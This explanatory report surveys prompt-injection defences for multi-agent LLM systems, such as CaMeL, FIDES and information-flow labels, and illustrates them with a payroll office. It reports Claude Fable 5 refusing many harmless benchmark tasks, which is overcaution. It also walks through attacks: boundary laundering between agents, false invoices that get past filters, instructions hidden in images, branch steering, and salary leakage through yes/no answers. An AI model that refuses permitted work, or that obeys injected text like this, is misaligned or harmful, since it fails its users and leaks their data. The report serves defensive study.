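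Researchers usually test such defences on a benchmark introduced in *AgentDojo* (2024), which originally had 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests. The tasks involve office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the benchmark places attacks where outsiders' text would normally appear, such as the body of an email. Ordinary code then checks the result, for example whether money has moved. By 2026 the benchmark had more than 900 combinations of tasks and attacks.

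Debenedetti was the lead author of both AgentDojo and CaMeL, so results from other researchers are especially useful. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, tested an adapted version of CaMeL on the original AgentDojo benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack, while SecureClaw completed 59. On the median task with GPT-4o, CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

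In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), including CaMeL co-author Ilia Shumailov, tested newer models. They divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialised agents under an orchestrator, then ran 949 attacks against each of five models. They set no security policies, so the results show the effect of fixing the plan in advance, without any check on the values. The last column gives results for multi-CaMeL, an extended version that also controls what agents send one another.

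| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Without CaMeL, a model can have a low attack success rate because it is too weak to carry out the attacker's tasks, rather than because it resists attacks. This may be true of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which completed only 27.8% of the ordinary tasks.

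On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the stronger models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The drop was probably smaller because a better model can write a program that anticipates more of what might happen. Peters-Gill and colleagues told the models in advance what format each tool's results would have, since the planning model can't look at a result and adapt.

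Fable 5's results on the AgentDojo tasks are harder to interpret. Peters-Gill and colleagues say it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks. But it completed 69.1% of those tasks without CaMeL, so it could have refused at most 30 in that run.

### Why separately protected agents can fail together

The few attacks that got past CaMeL in this test all used messages between agents. An agent's planning model never sees the results of its tools, but its program can insert those results into a message to another agent. The second agent treats the message as its user's instruction, so its planning model reads all of it, including the tool results. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

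The researchers demonstrated the attack on three agents running on GPT-5.2, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had hidden an instruction, and the orchestrator put the summary into its message to a notification agent. The notification agent sent the summary to the colleague but also emailed it to an outsider. The other two agents had followed exactly the plans they would have followed without the attack.

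Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that this problem affects any tree of two or more agents in which some tool returns untrusted data and the agents are flexible enough to pass one tool's result to another. In every such tree, some user request will let the untrusted data determine an agent's plan, even with CaMeL on each agent.

Multi-CaMeL adds a second channel between agents. Agents send instructions in a message and put anything derived from a tool's output in a separate set of variables, which the receiving agent's planning model can't see. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. In the office, the planner could pass a summary as a variable and tell the action model to send "the attached summary" to the clerk.

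None of the 949 attacks on multi-CaMeL succeeded, though the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. The extra restriction lowered performance on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points. The guarantee covers only agents that call one another in a tree, so it wouldn't cover the false payroll entry from earlier, which reaches the records model through a shared database.

### Six design patterns and a gatekeeper

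CaMeL is meant for assistants that can take on many kinds of task, but a narrower system can often use a simpler design. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | What it forbids | A task it still allows | What an attacker can still do |
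|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model sees no results from its actions | Directing a customer to the right settings page | Choose a listed action, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan-then-execute | Results can't change the list of actions | Emailing today's schedule to a manager | Alter the text of the email |
| Map-reduce | Each document goes to a separate model, which returns only a restricted answer | Finding the invoices in a folder | Get a false document counted as an invoice |
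| Dual model | The planning model never sees untrusted text | Drafting a reply to an email | Alter the draft |
| Code-then-execute | The system does only what a program written in advance allows | Finding and booking a suitable hotel | Alter values within the program |
| Context-minimisation | The user's request leaves the prompt after the first step | Looking up the price of a car | Influence the first lookup |

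CaMeL uses code-then-execute. Unlike the others, context-minimisation guards against the user, who might try to talk a sales assistant into a discount.

How much usefulness an agent loses by following a fixed plan depends on its job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little, because a stranger's email should rarely decide which actions the assistant takes. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because it can no longer use the results to decide whether it needs another query. A fixed plan may also permit too much, since an assistant limited to finding and moving files could still move a confidential file to a public drive.

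Brauchler's *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures* describes the gatekeeper pattern, which is closely related to the dual-model design. A user-facing model can call sensitive functions but never receives untrusted text. When a task involves such text, ordinary backend code gives it to a data-facing model that cannot call sensitive functions. The code combines both models' output for the user, then puts a placeholder in the user-facing model's history in place of the untrusted output. The same model can fill both roles, as long as the software gives each role different tools.

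The placeholder matters most in a long conversation. If the clerk asks a follow-up question and the software includes the earlier summary in the planner's prompt, the stranger's text reaches the planner one turn late. Brauchler would let numbers and choices from a fixed list pass through if ordinary code checks them, since an injection could also manipulate a model doing the checking. The pattern's main weakness is that an attacker who controls anything the user-facing model reads gains access to all of that model's functions.

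### Should the separation be enforced outside the model?

Everything described so far assumes that software outside the model must enforce the separation. Brauchler argues for this in his talk on guardrails, the filters and instructions meant to keep a model safe. He considers them a useful extra layer but not a security boundary, because they work statistically and attackers will eventually bypass all of them. Willison similarly argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks fails as a security measure, because an attacker will look for the other 1%.

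Rewording an attack can help it get past a filter. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite each attack over six rounds, telling it only how often each version succeeded. On GPT-4o-mini, the PIGuard filter stopped all of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeeded. With another filter, DataFilter, the success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, because it tracks where each value came from, which rewording doesn't change. However, on four of the five models, it also reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed more than any other defence did.

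The opposing position is that better-trained models and filters can provide much of the protection with fewer drawbacks. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test without CaMeL, whereas GPT-4.1 had failed more than a third of the time. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested defences on newly generated attacks, 17.5% of which succeeded with no defence. A filter called PromptArmor reduced this to 7.5%, and the system still completed 90% of its tasks. CaMeL reduced it to 2.5%, but the system completed only 27.5% of its tasks. All the reported percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL may have stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor. On these figures, PromptArmor is clearly the better choice for a system that does nothing very dangerous.

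GPT-5.5's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed and most are now well known. In the same test of newly generated attacks, the selected original AgentDojo attacks never succeeded, even against an undefended agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading the score as general immunity, and cite a large red-teaming competition in which every frontier model failed at least some of the time. Training a model to ignore instructions in outside text doesn't always help. SecAlign 70B, which was trained this way, failed against 17.5% of the new attacks, the same rate as the undefended agent.

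A small failure rate also adds up. If an attacker sends 100 different emails and each has an independent 1.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

```
1 − 0.985^100 ≈ 0.78
```

But the same calculation gives 92% at CaMeL's measured rate of 2.5%, so percentages alone don't justify outside enforcement. A better argument is that engineers can usually find and remove the cause of a structural failure. Every attack that got past separately protected agents used boundary laundering, and one rule about messages stopped them all. A filter's misses rarely share a single cause that engineers could remove.

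The office should therefore use outside enforcement for anything that moves money or payroll data. Training and filters are still worth having for harm that no check on a tool call can catch, such as a misleading summary. The warning paragraph that stopped self-copying texts in *Mind Viruses* is a defence of this kind that is easy to add.

### When the plan depends on the text

Some tasks can't have a fixed plan. Ma and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list at a certain web address. CaMeL's planning model can't write a program for this because it isn't allowed to read the list. Only 4 of the 57 AgentDojo tasks that Ma and colleagues used leave the choice of action open like this, so the benchmark may understate how much a fixed plan limits an agent.

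A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, has more such tasks (12 of 60). *StepGuard* (2026) explains that it tests planning that changes as the agent works, and that it includes some helpful third-party instructions the agent should follow. Ma and colleagues report that in an earlier evaluation CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks with any model tested. No attack succeeded either, but that counts for little when the system completes no tasks. Missing policies may explain some of the failure. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn tests because it needs extensive policies for each group of tasks.

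Open-ended tasks are also where an agent most needs protection. With no defence, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of cases where the user left the action open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more specific kinds of request. (The first figure comes from only 24 cases.)

A planning model can write branches into its program for some possibilities, such as an email that asks for a pay statement or one that reports a change of address. The email's content then determines which branch runs, and an attacker can exploit this in an attack researchers call branch steering. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested the attack on agents that operate a computer through its screen. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice fooled an agent that had no defence against such tricks. Comparing the screen with the page's underlying code caught only some disguised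 advertisements.

Whoever writes the untrusted content can choose among the planned branches but can't add one, so every branch has to be safe for them to choose. Situations that no branch covers are harder to handle. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) treats recovery from unexpected states as an open problem, because the obvious solution, showing the planning model what went wrong, could expose it to hostile text.

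### Too many requests for approval

CaMeL prompts the user for approval when an address is unknown, but users who get many such requests may approve them without checking. In 2023, Willison predicted that approvals would fail for this reason, and Debenedetti and colleagues list user fatigue among CaMeL's limitations.

Even a careful user may miss an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an attacker can hide stolen data in an email using invisible characters, and that emails are much harder to check through a voice assistant than on a computer. Brauchler shows a model asking the user to approve a friend request but calling a function that transfers money. To prevent this, ordinary code should write the approval question from the actual function call.

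The office's address-on-file rule keeps the number of questions down because the clerk has to approve only changes to the records, which are rare enough to check properly.

### A false bill with no instruction in it

A false document with no instruction in it can also get past a filter. Ma and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked a banking agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The standard attack added a message to the AI assistant in the file, and the PIGuard filter removed it. The rewritten attack looked like an ordinary invoice, with a small verification fee and the attacker's account as the payee. PIGuard did not flag it, so the agent paid the attacker and reported that the bill was settled.

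As with the false vehicle positions described earlier, separating instructions from data wouldn't have helped. A CaMeL policy that refused payments to account numbers taken from untrusted files would also block genuine bills, because their account numbers come from files too. The system has to check the account number against a record the attacker can't change, such as a list of approved suppliers, or have a clerk call the supplier on a phone number the office already has.

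This works for account numbers and addresses because the office can keep a trusted list of them, but it often can't keep one for the other claims in an email. If a former employee falsely writes that a manager promised them a bonus, the mail reader can summarise the claim accurately, every policy check can pass, and the clerk who reads the summary may still believe it.

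## How can security labels follow data through several models?

Security labels can follow data through several models if ordinary software attaches them, combines them whenever a model reads more than one item, and checks them before each action. CaMeL's interpreter does this for the values in a single program. In a pipeline, the labels must also stay with the data at every hand-off, so the receiving software must be able to read and verify them. The main drawback is that combined labels only get stricter, so a long task can leave a system unable to do much.

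### Ordering and combining labels

Security engineers call this approach information-flow control. Dorothy Denning gave it a mathematical form in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). As *SPA* (2026) explains, each value has a security class, and information may flow from one class to another only if the order of the classes allows it.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels with two parts, one for confidentiality and one for integrity. Confidential is more restrictive than public, and untrusted is more restrictive than trusted, because a system may do less with untrusted data. The four possible labels form a lattice, in which data may flow upwards but not down:

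```
              (confidential, untrusted)
               /                     \
(public, untrusted)          (confidential, trusted)
               \                     /
                  (public, trusted)
```

The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the lowest label that is at least as restrictive as both. Software can calculate it one part at a time. For a stranger's email and a payroll record:

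```
email                  = (public, untrusted)
payroll record         = (confidential, trusted)
email ⊔ payroll record = (confidential, untrusted)
```

A summary of someone's pay data and a stranger's text could reveal the pay and could also contain the stranger's instructions, so it needs the restrictions of both sources. The join of their labels therefore takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity, as the two rules for setting a model's level do. Data can then flow in the same directions as in Bell–LaPadula for confidentiality and Biba for integrity.

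A confidentiality label can also be a list of permitted readers, in which case the join is the intersection of the lists. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an agent that answers Alex's mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has sent a question. Once the agent has read both emails, the label on its reply is:

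```
{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}
```

The agent can't send that reply to Marco without approval, even though nobody has attacked the system. The label depends on what the model read, so the software doesn't need to find a sales figure in the reply. The label also covers a paraphrase that a text filter might miss.

### FIDES, step by step

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a system called FIDES around these labels. Suppose a clerk tells the office's planner to open a case if the latest email contains a request for a pay statement.

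1. FIDES labels the clerk's request public and trusted. The planner's context, meaning everything in its prompt, starts with that label.
2. The planner calls a tool to fetch the email, and the tool labels the text public and untrusted.
3. Adding the text to the prompt would make the planner's context untrusted. FIDES therefore hides the text in a variable, as in the dual-model design.
4. The planner has a quarantined model answer whether the email asks for a pay statement. The software lets this model output only "yes" or "no", and stores the answer in a second variable.
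5. The planner opens the second variable. The answer is untrusted, but its label also records that it is only a yes or a no.
6. The planner calls the tool that opens a case. Before running the tool, FIDES checks the labels against the tool's policy, which may accept an untrusted yes or no but not untrusted text.

FIDES hides a result only if showing it would make the context's label stricter, so the planner can still read trusted results directly. The planner can also open a variable that contains free text, but the planner's context then takes on the text's label, and policies may block its later actions.

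Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. One allows a consequential action only if untrusted data hasn't influenced it. The other allows data to leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The second policy limits what an attacker can gain from a prompt injection, but doesn't stop the injection itself. A developer can also set different requirements for different parts of an action. For example, a tool that sends mail might require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message.

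### What the guarantee covers

The formal guarantee is called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the office's stored data that differ only in confidential items, and let g be the effect of a particular sequence of steps. Explicit secrecy requires that:

```
if d₁ and d₂ have the same public data,
then g(d₁) and g(d₂) have the same public data
```

In other words, the steps don't copy confidential data into public places. But the guarantee applies only to a given sequence of steps, so it doesn't cover what an observer could learn from the choice of steps. Suppose the planner learns from a confidential file whether Ben has been dismissed, and cancels his parking space only if he has. The cancellation contains no payroll data, but the car park's operator can guess what happened. A stronger guarantee would cover this, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, because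 it would essentially forbid any public action after the system had read something confidential. The weaker guarantee also doesn't cover leaks through timing or the size of network packets.

The guarantee also assumes that the user's request, the models, their standing instructions and the tool descriptions are all trustworthy, so it does not cover a backdoor in the planner. The labels and policies must be correct as well. If the office labels its payroll database trusted, the false entry from earlier is trusted too.

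A tool that remembers earlier calls can also lead to a wrong label. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) reports such a case in CaMeL. Suppose a tool receives a payroll record in one call and repeats it in answer to a harmless question in the next. If the software bases the second answer's label on the second call alone, it will label the payroll record public. FIDES's formal model includes the stored data a tool may read, but someone has to specify correctly what that data is.

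### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with two simpler planners on AgentDojo. The ordinary planner reads everything its tools return. The "hide only" planner stores restricted results in variables but has no quarantined model and can't open the variables. The table shows how many attacks succeeded with GPT-4o, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The shares are averages that weight AgentDojo's four environments equally.

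| Planner | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 152 | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| Hide only | No | 0 | 46.5% | 18.1% |
| FIDES | No | 21 | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 0 | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| Hide only | Yes | 0 | 45.9% | 20.2% |
| FIDES | Yes | 0 | 50.0% | 60.8% |

The policy checks stopped every attack, even with the ordinary planner. Under those checks, FIDES completed more tasks than the ordinary planner, by about 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1. The ordinary planner did better on travel tasks, however, because many of them used tools that the policies allowed even after the planner had read untrusted text.

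The zeros come after a manual correction. AgentDojo itself counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, and 20 against the ordinary planner with checks. Costa and colleagues excluded attacks that AgentDojo counted even though a policy had blocked the action, actions that the policies allowed, and attacks that changed only the text of an answer. One of the text attacks made the assistant recommend a particular place to visit, which could still mislead a user. (They also write that almost all attacks succeeded against the unprotected planner, but if they ran at least AgentDojo's original 629 tests, 152 is less than a quarter.)

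More importantly, they labelled as untrusted every data field that at least one AgentDojo attack targets. A developer doesn't normally know in advance where attackers will write, so the zeros show what the checks can do when the labels are right. The researchers also left out the fixed answer formats, which they found unnecessary for most tasks, so the results provide little evidence of how well those formats work.

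### The release in Microsoft's Agent Framework

On 20 May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) illustrates it with an agent that sorts bug reports. An attacker files a public report with a hidden instruction to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a comment. The framework lets the agent read the file but then labels the agent's context private, and it blocks the comment because the commenting tool accepts only public data. The developer can have the framework ask a person for approval instead.

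The framework combines labels automatically, but developers must supply the first labels for the data each tool returns. They must also state which sensitive tools refuse untrusted input and how confidential a tool's input may be. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats its output as trusted and public. In the office, a new tool for reading scanned letters could then pass a stranger's words to the planner as if a clerk had written them. Microsoft asked developers whether the default should be untrusted. It clearly should be for a system that reads outside mail, because a forgotten label would then block some work instead of letting an attack through.

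### How one restricted item restricts everything

Because a language model mixes everything in its prompt, software normally has to label the whole output with the join of all the input labels. Once a model has read one payroll record, everything it writes is labeled confidential until the software clears its context. Researchers call this label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the end state, in which every item carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

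A short calculation shows how quickly this happens. Suppose one model makes m tool calls in random order, and b of them return restricted data. If nothing clears the context, the expected share of calls that return restricted data or come after one that did is:

```
b(m + 1) / (m(b + 1))
```

With 20 calls, one restricted result affects 52.5% of them on average, and four affect 84%.

Hiding restricted data in variables delays this by keeping the planner's context clean. But the planner can't act on data it hasn't seen, and a hidden summary can still mislead the person who reads it. A task such as "do whatever this file asks" may force the planner to open the variable. Costa and colleagues found that many of FIDES's failures on AgentDojo's banking tasks came from such requests, which the policies blocked as intended.

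Another approach lets the planner see only a limited answer, such as yes or no. Each answer leaks a small amount of information.

The system can also relabel data, by declassifying something confidential or endorsing something untrusted, but an attacker may cause the relabelling. One safeguard is to allow automatic declassification only if untrusted text hasn't influenced the request. Microsoft demonstrates this with a policy for posting to a group chat. The policy allows a message if the context is trusted or if every member of the chat is already allowed to read the content. Otherwise, the software asks the user and lists who would gain access. The user gets fewer questions than if every message needed approval, but can still give the wrong answer. A developer could instead have a filter upgrade a document to trusted when it finds no injection, but the office would then be relying on the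 filter again.

Another method lowers an answer's label without relabelling any of the inputs. Software estimates which inputs influenced the answer, then has the model write it again from those inputs alone, so the new answer needs only their labels. But the choice of inputs may depend on the confidential data that the software left out, and explicit secrecy doesn't cover this kind of leak.

### How much can limited answers leak?

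If each answer has k possible values, n answers can carry at most:

```
n × log₂(k) bits
```

A yes-or-no answer carries at most log₂(2) = 1 bit, but 20 of them can distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possibilities. That is why 20 replies from a compromised records model were enough to reveal a salary below one million. An uncompromised model can leak just as much if an attacker can get a planner to ask whether Ben earns at least 500,000, then, if not, whether he earns at least 250,000, and so on. Each answer halves the range, which is under 1,000 after 10 answers and under 1 after 20.

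Data leaks faster when there are more possible answers. With eight options, each answer carries up to three bits, so seven answers are enough. An error message can also act as an extra option. If the records model can answer yes, answer no or fail, each reply carries up to log₂(3) ≈ 1.58 bits, and 13 replies are enough.

FIDES's labels don't count how many answers a planner has received. The join of two yes/no labels is still a yes/no label, so the label is the same after 20 answers as after one. The office would need a separate limit on how many answers a planner can get about each employee, and it would have to carry over between sessions. Even with that limit, a single yes/no answer may reveal too much if the question is whether Ben has been dismissed.

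Repeated answers also give an attacker more influence. An attacker who determines ten yes/no answers with one email can choose among up to 1,024 paths through a planner's program. Some combinations of steps may be unsafe even if each step is safe on its own.

### Following a label from one model to another

In the design with four zones, a clerk had to handle Ben's question about why his pay had fallen, because no model had access to both his email and his pay. Labels would let the records model draft an answer from the email, which is public and untrusted, and the payroll record, which only Ben and the payroll staff may read. The draft would therefore be untrusted like the email and restricted to the same readers as the payroll record.

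The records model's software signs the text and the label together and sends them to the action model's software, which verifies the signature and stores the draft in a variable. When the action model tries to send the draft, its software checks that the recipient is one of the permitted readers and that the address comes from the office's own records. The table shows what could go wrong if a stranger got the action model to use a different address.

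| What happens to the label | What the receiving software assumes | What happens to the draft |
|---|---|---|
| It arrives intact | Untrusted, readable by Ben and the payroll staff | The software blocks the stranger's address |
| The receiver drops it | Trusted and public, if that is the default | The stranger gets Ben's pay details |
| A compromised relay changes it, and there is no signature | Whatever the attacker wrote | The stranger gets Ben's pay details |
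| It is missing or the signature is wrong, and the receiver is cautious | Untrusted and confidential, with no permitted readers | Nobody gets the draft, not even Ben |

The cautious rule is right for payroll, although it means that a software fault can stop the office's replies. Dropped labels are a realistic problem. Microsoft puts labels in an optional metadata field of the Model Context Protocol so that programs that don't support labels keep working, but those programs will presumably ignore the labels.

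In *Agentic AI Defense*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) tested signed labels against an instruction hidden in the logo of an email signature. A text scanner misses the instruction, but one of the system's tools decodes it, and one agent passes it to the next. Without a defence, all the attacks leaked secrets. A keyword scanner still let 62.5% through, and signed labels stopped all of them. Unsigned labels worked equally well within one trusted part of the system but failed when they passed through a compromised agent. The signed labels blocked a third of legitimate tasks until the researchers added an audited way to relabel data as trusted. The test used only 24 hidden instructions, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular success rate.

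A signature isn't enough if a compromised agent can present a genuine label that belongs to another, trusted item. In Yocam and colleagues' design, the software that carries the agents' tool calls keeps its own record of which data entered each context and bases its decisions on that record. The agents never hold the signing key. *PCM* (2026), which proposes verifiable messages between agents, cites a similar principle from software supply chains: the platform should produce the record of origin, because a compromised step could falsify its own. Yocam and colleagues' signatures use one secret key for both signing and checking, so two companies sharing that key could forge each other's labels. To prevent this, they would need public-key signatures.

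Some systems put the label in the prompt as plain text and rely on the model to follow it. *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (Mahapatra, 2026) tested how such labels affect what an agent sends to a remote agent, using records that contained the same personal details under three different headings.

| Model | Marked confidential | No marking | Marked public and fine to share |
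|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

Each count is the number of trials in which the agent sent at least one of the details word for word. The trials covered ten scenarios with four repeats each. Leaks from unmarked records were too rare to show whether a confidential marking helps. But the results for Sonnet 5 suggest that anyone who can write "public" at the top of a record may be able to make some models share it. Software that checked a separate label wouldn't depend on the heading.

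### Labels across several agents

Labels can also be applied to a whole group of agents. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that does this through mandatory access control, in which a central policy decides what is allowed and the agents can't change it. SEAgent labels each agent, tool and database in advance, then graphs how information moves between them during a task. One policy blocks any path from an unfiltered outside source to a tool that makes a sensitive change, however many agents lie in between. In the office, this would block the path from a stranger's email to the payroll data even if the email went through the planner first.

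Ji and colleagues report that no attack succeeded in their tests of SEAgent, which included AgentDojo and attacks relayed between agents. But SEAgent allows any action that no policy matches, so an attack that nobody anticipated could still get through. A user can also choose to "always allow" a blocked pattern, which creates a permanent exception. For payroll, the office should instead block any action that the policies don't mention.

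*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) addresses harmful tasks that a system has split into innocent-looking parts. For example, one agent reads a password, another rewrites the text, and a third sends it out. SafeFlow carries labels such as "sensitive read" and "external send" along with the messages between agents, and holds back irreversible actions until it has checked the whole path. Across four benchmarks, it reduced the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell by four or five percentage points. When the researchers added jailbreaks, between 19.1% and 32.3% of attacks succeeded. A language model assigns the labels, so an attacker who gets it to omit one can avoid the rule that depends on that label. FIDES's labels don't have this weakness because they come from the data's source.

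Labels can also give a quarantined model more freedom. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), the software restricts a sub-agent's tools only after the sub-agent has read something untrusted. *ActPlane* (2026) attaches labels to files and programs at the operating-system level, so a label can survive when one agent saves a file and another opens it later. That would help with the false payroll entry if the action model's program already carried an untrusted label when it wrote the entry.

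The arrangement of the agents affects how far labels spread. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each, without using any language models. They divided each task's calls among five agents and measured the share of calls that involved a restricted label. With four sensitive calls, that share was about five percentage points higher when everything went through a central agent than when the agents were connected directly, because the central agent picked up the label of whatever it relayed. This supports the office's decision to send pay statements straight from the records model to the action model.

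Using more agents also reduced the spread of labels, as did giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents. But connecting every pair of agents directly creates many more connections to monitor. Gregory and colleagues also counted every restricted call as a loss, although a real policy would allow some. But labels spread widely even in the best possible layout, and the researchers conclude that such systems will still need a safe way to relabel data.

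## How is an attack contained once one model is compromised?

An operator contains an attack by cutting the compromised model's connections, working out what it could have affected, and cleaning or replacing all of that before reconnecting the model. Waiting for the other models to correct the problem is a poor plan, since the pipeline in Bappy and colleagues' tests rarely recovered after a successful attack. Restarting the compromised model isn't enough, because the attacker's text may be in a file the model rereads at startup.

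### Finding what the mail reader could have affected

An engineer starts at the compromised model and traces every way the attack could spread from it, including each message the model can send, each file it can write, and each permission it can use or pass on. The engineer then repeats this for everything the attack could reach, until nothing new turns up. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists four channels to follow: messages, shared memory, the arguments of tool calls, and shared files. Files are easy to overlook, but in one study the survey describes, where agents left planted goals in memory for later agents to pursue, some used shared files when the memory feature was off.

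ANSSI recommends mapping the libraries, data sources and applications connected to a model before training begins, so an office that follows this advice already has most of the map when an incident starts. For the office as first drawn, before its division into zones, the search gives these results:

| Connection removed | What a compromised mail reader can still affect |
|---|---|
| None | Planner, records model, action model, outgoing mail, payroll data |
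| Mail reader → planner | Nothing |
| Planner → action model | Planner, records model |
| Action model → payroll data | Planner, records model, action model, outgoing mail |
| Planner → records model | The same five as with no connection removed |

In the last row, an attack can still reach the records model through files. The planner can no longer message the records model, but it can get the action model to change the payroll data that the records model reads.

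If the office knows that the mail reader is compromised, it should disconnect the mail reader from the planner. If it only suspects that something is wrong, disconnecting the planner from the action model is a better first step. That protects outgoing mail and payroll data whether the problem is in the mail reader, the planner or the records model.

Cutting a connection doesn't undo what already crossed it, so the engineer also needs the times of past messages. An attack can spread along a path only if each step happened after the one before it. Suppose the hostile email arrived at 10:00. An order that the planner sent at 9:55 is safe, but if the planner saved a note at 10:05, every model that has opened the note since then goes on the list of possibly compromised models.

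### What the logs need to contain

ANSSI treats traceability as a security requirement in its own right, because it helps people investigate and repair an incident. It recommends logging:

- users' queries, and how the software processes them before they reach the model
- calls to plugins (add-on tools) and requests for additional data
- the work of the output filters, and the answers that users receive

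The log should record what the user wrote separately from what the software sent to the model. If a clerk asks for a summary of the latest email and that email contains hostile text, the text appears only in what the software sent. ANSSI wants enough detail to reconstruct an event completely. Such logs contain personal data, so the office must protect them and limit how long it keeps them.

To trace an attack across several models, the office also needs a way to link their logs. Software can give every message a number and list its "parents", meaning the earlier messages and records in the sender's prompt. The payroll theft would then look like this:

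```
m1  outside mail  → mail reader     parents: none
m2  mail reader   → planner         parents: m1
m3  planner       → records model   parents: m2
m4  records model → planner         parents: m3, payroll file (version 81)
m5  planner       → action model    parents: m2, m4
m6  action model  → outgoing mail   parents: m5
```

Investigators can follow the parents back from m6 to find the hostile email, then follow the links forward from m1 to find everything the email may have influenced. Timestamps alone wouldn't be enough, because dozens of other emails may have arrived shortly before m6.

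Each record should also include:

- a task number that stays the same in every model's log
- the time, and the credentials of the sender and receiver
- the full prompt and output, or a link to a protected copy
- any tool call, with its arguments, its result and the permit it used
- any file or memory entry that the model read or wrote, with its version number
- the versions of the model's weights and standing instructions

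Stored memories also need a record of where they came from. Without one, investigators of the false payroll entry could trace Friday's wrong answer to the database but no further. In *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), each memory item carries a record of its source, its current status and the earlier items it came from. As with signed labels, software outside the models should write all these records.

### The order of response

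The first two steps limit further harm, and the others depend on evidence that a hasty cleanup could destroy.

1. **Stop outgoing messages.** The office blocks the model's messages, tool calls and file writes at the connection. It shouldn't switch the model off yet, because the current prompt may exist only in the running program.
2. **Revoke credentials.** Blocking messages doesn't cancel a permit that the model has already passed on or a password that it has leaked. The office should replace the credentials of everything within the attacker's reach. ANSSI's advice to use temporary tokens for privileged operations limits the damage if the office misses one.
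3. **Preserve logs.** Staff copy the logs, current prompts and memory files to a place that none of the models can change.
4. **Inspect stored memory.** They look for anything derived from the hostile message, in shared files as well as in the model's own memory.
5. **Restore a known state.** This covers the weights, instructions, memory and data. The copies must date from before the first hostile message, so the latest backup may be too recent. Staff then have to re-enter genuine changes made since.
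6. **Reconnect in stages.** The mail reader might first write summaries that only a clerk sees, then send forms to the planner while the action model remains disconnected. ANSSI counts a new connection to another application as a privileged operation that needs approval, and it makes sense to treat a restored connection the same way.

All this could take days, and the office still has to pay people. It therefore needs the non-AI fallback that ANSSI wants built into every project. Clerks would look up pay statements and send them by hand, so they need to keep the access and skills for it. Otherwise, the office will be under pressure to reconnect the models before it has finished cleaning them.

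### Why restarting the model is not enough

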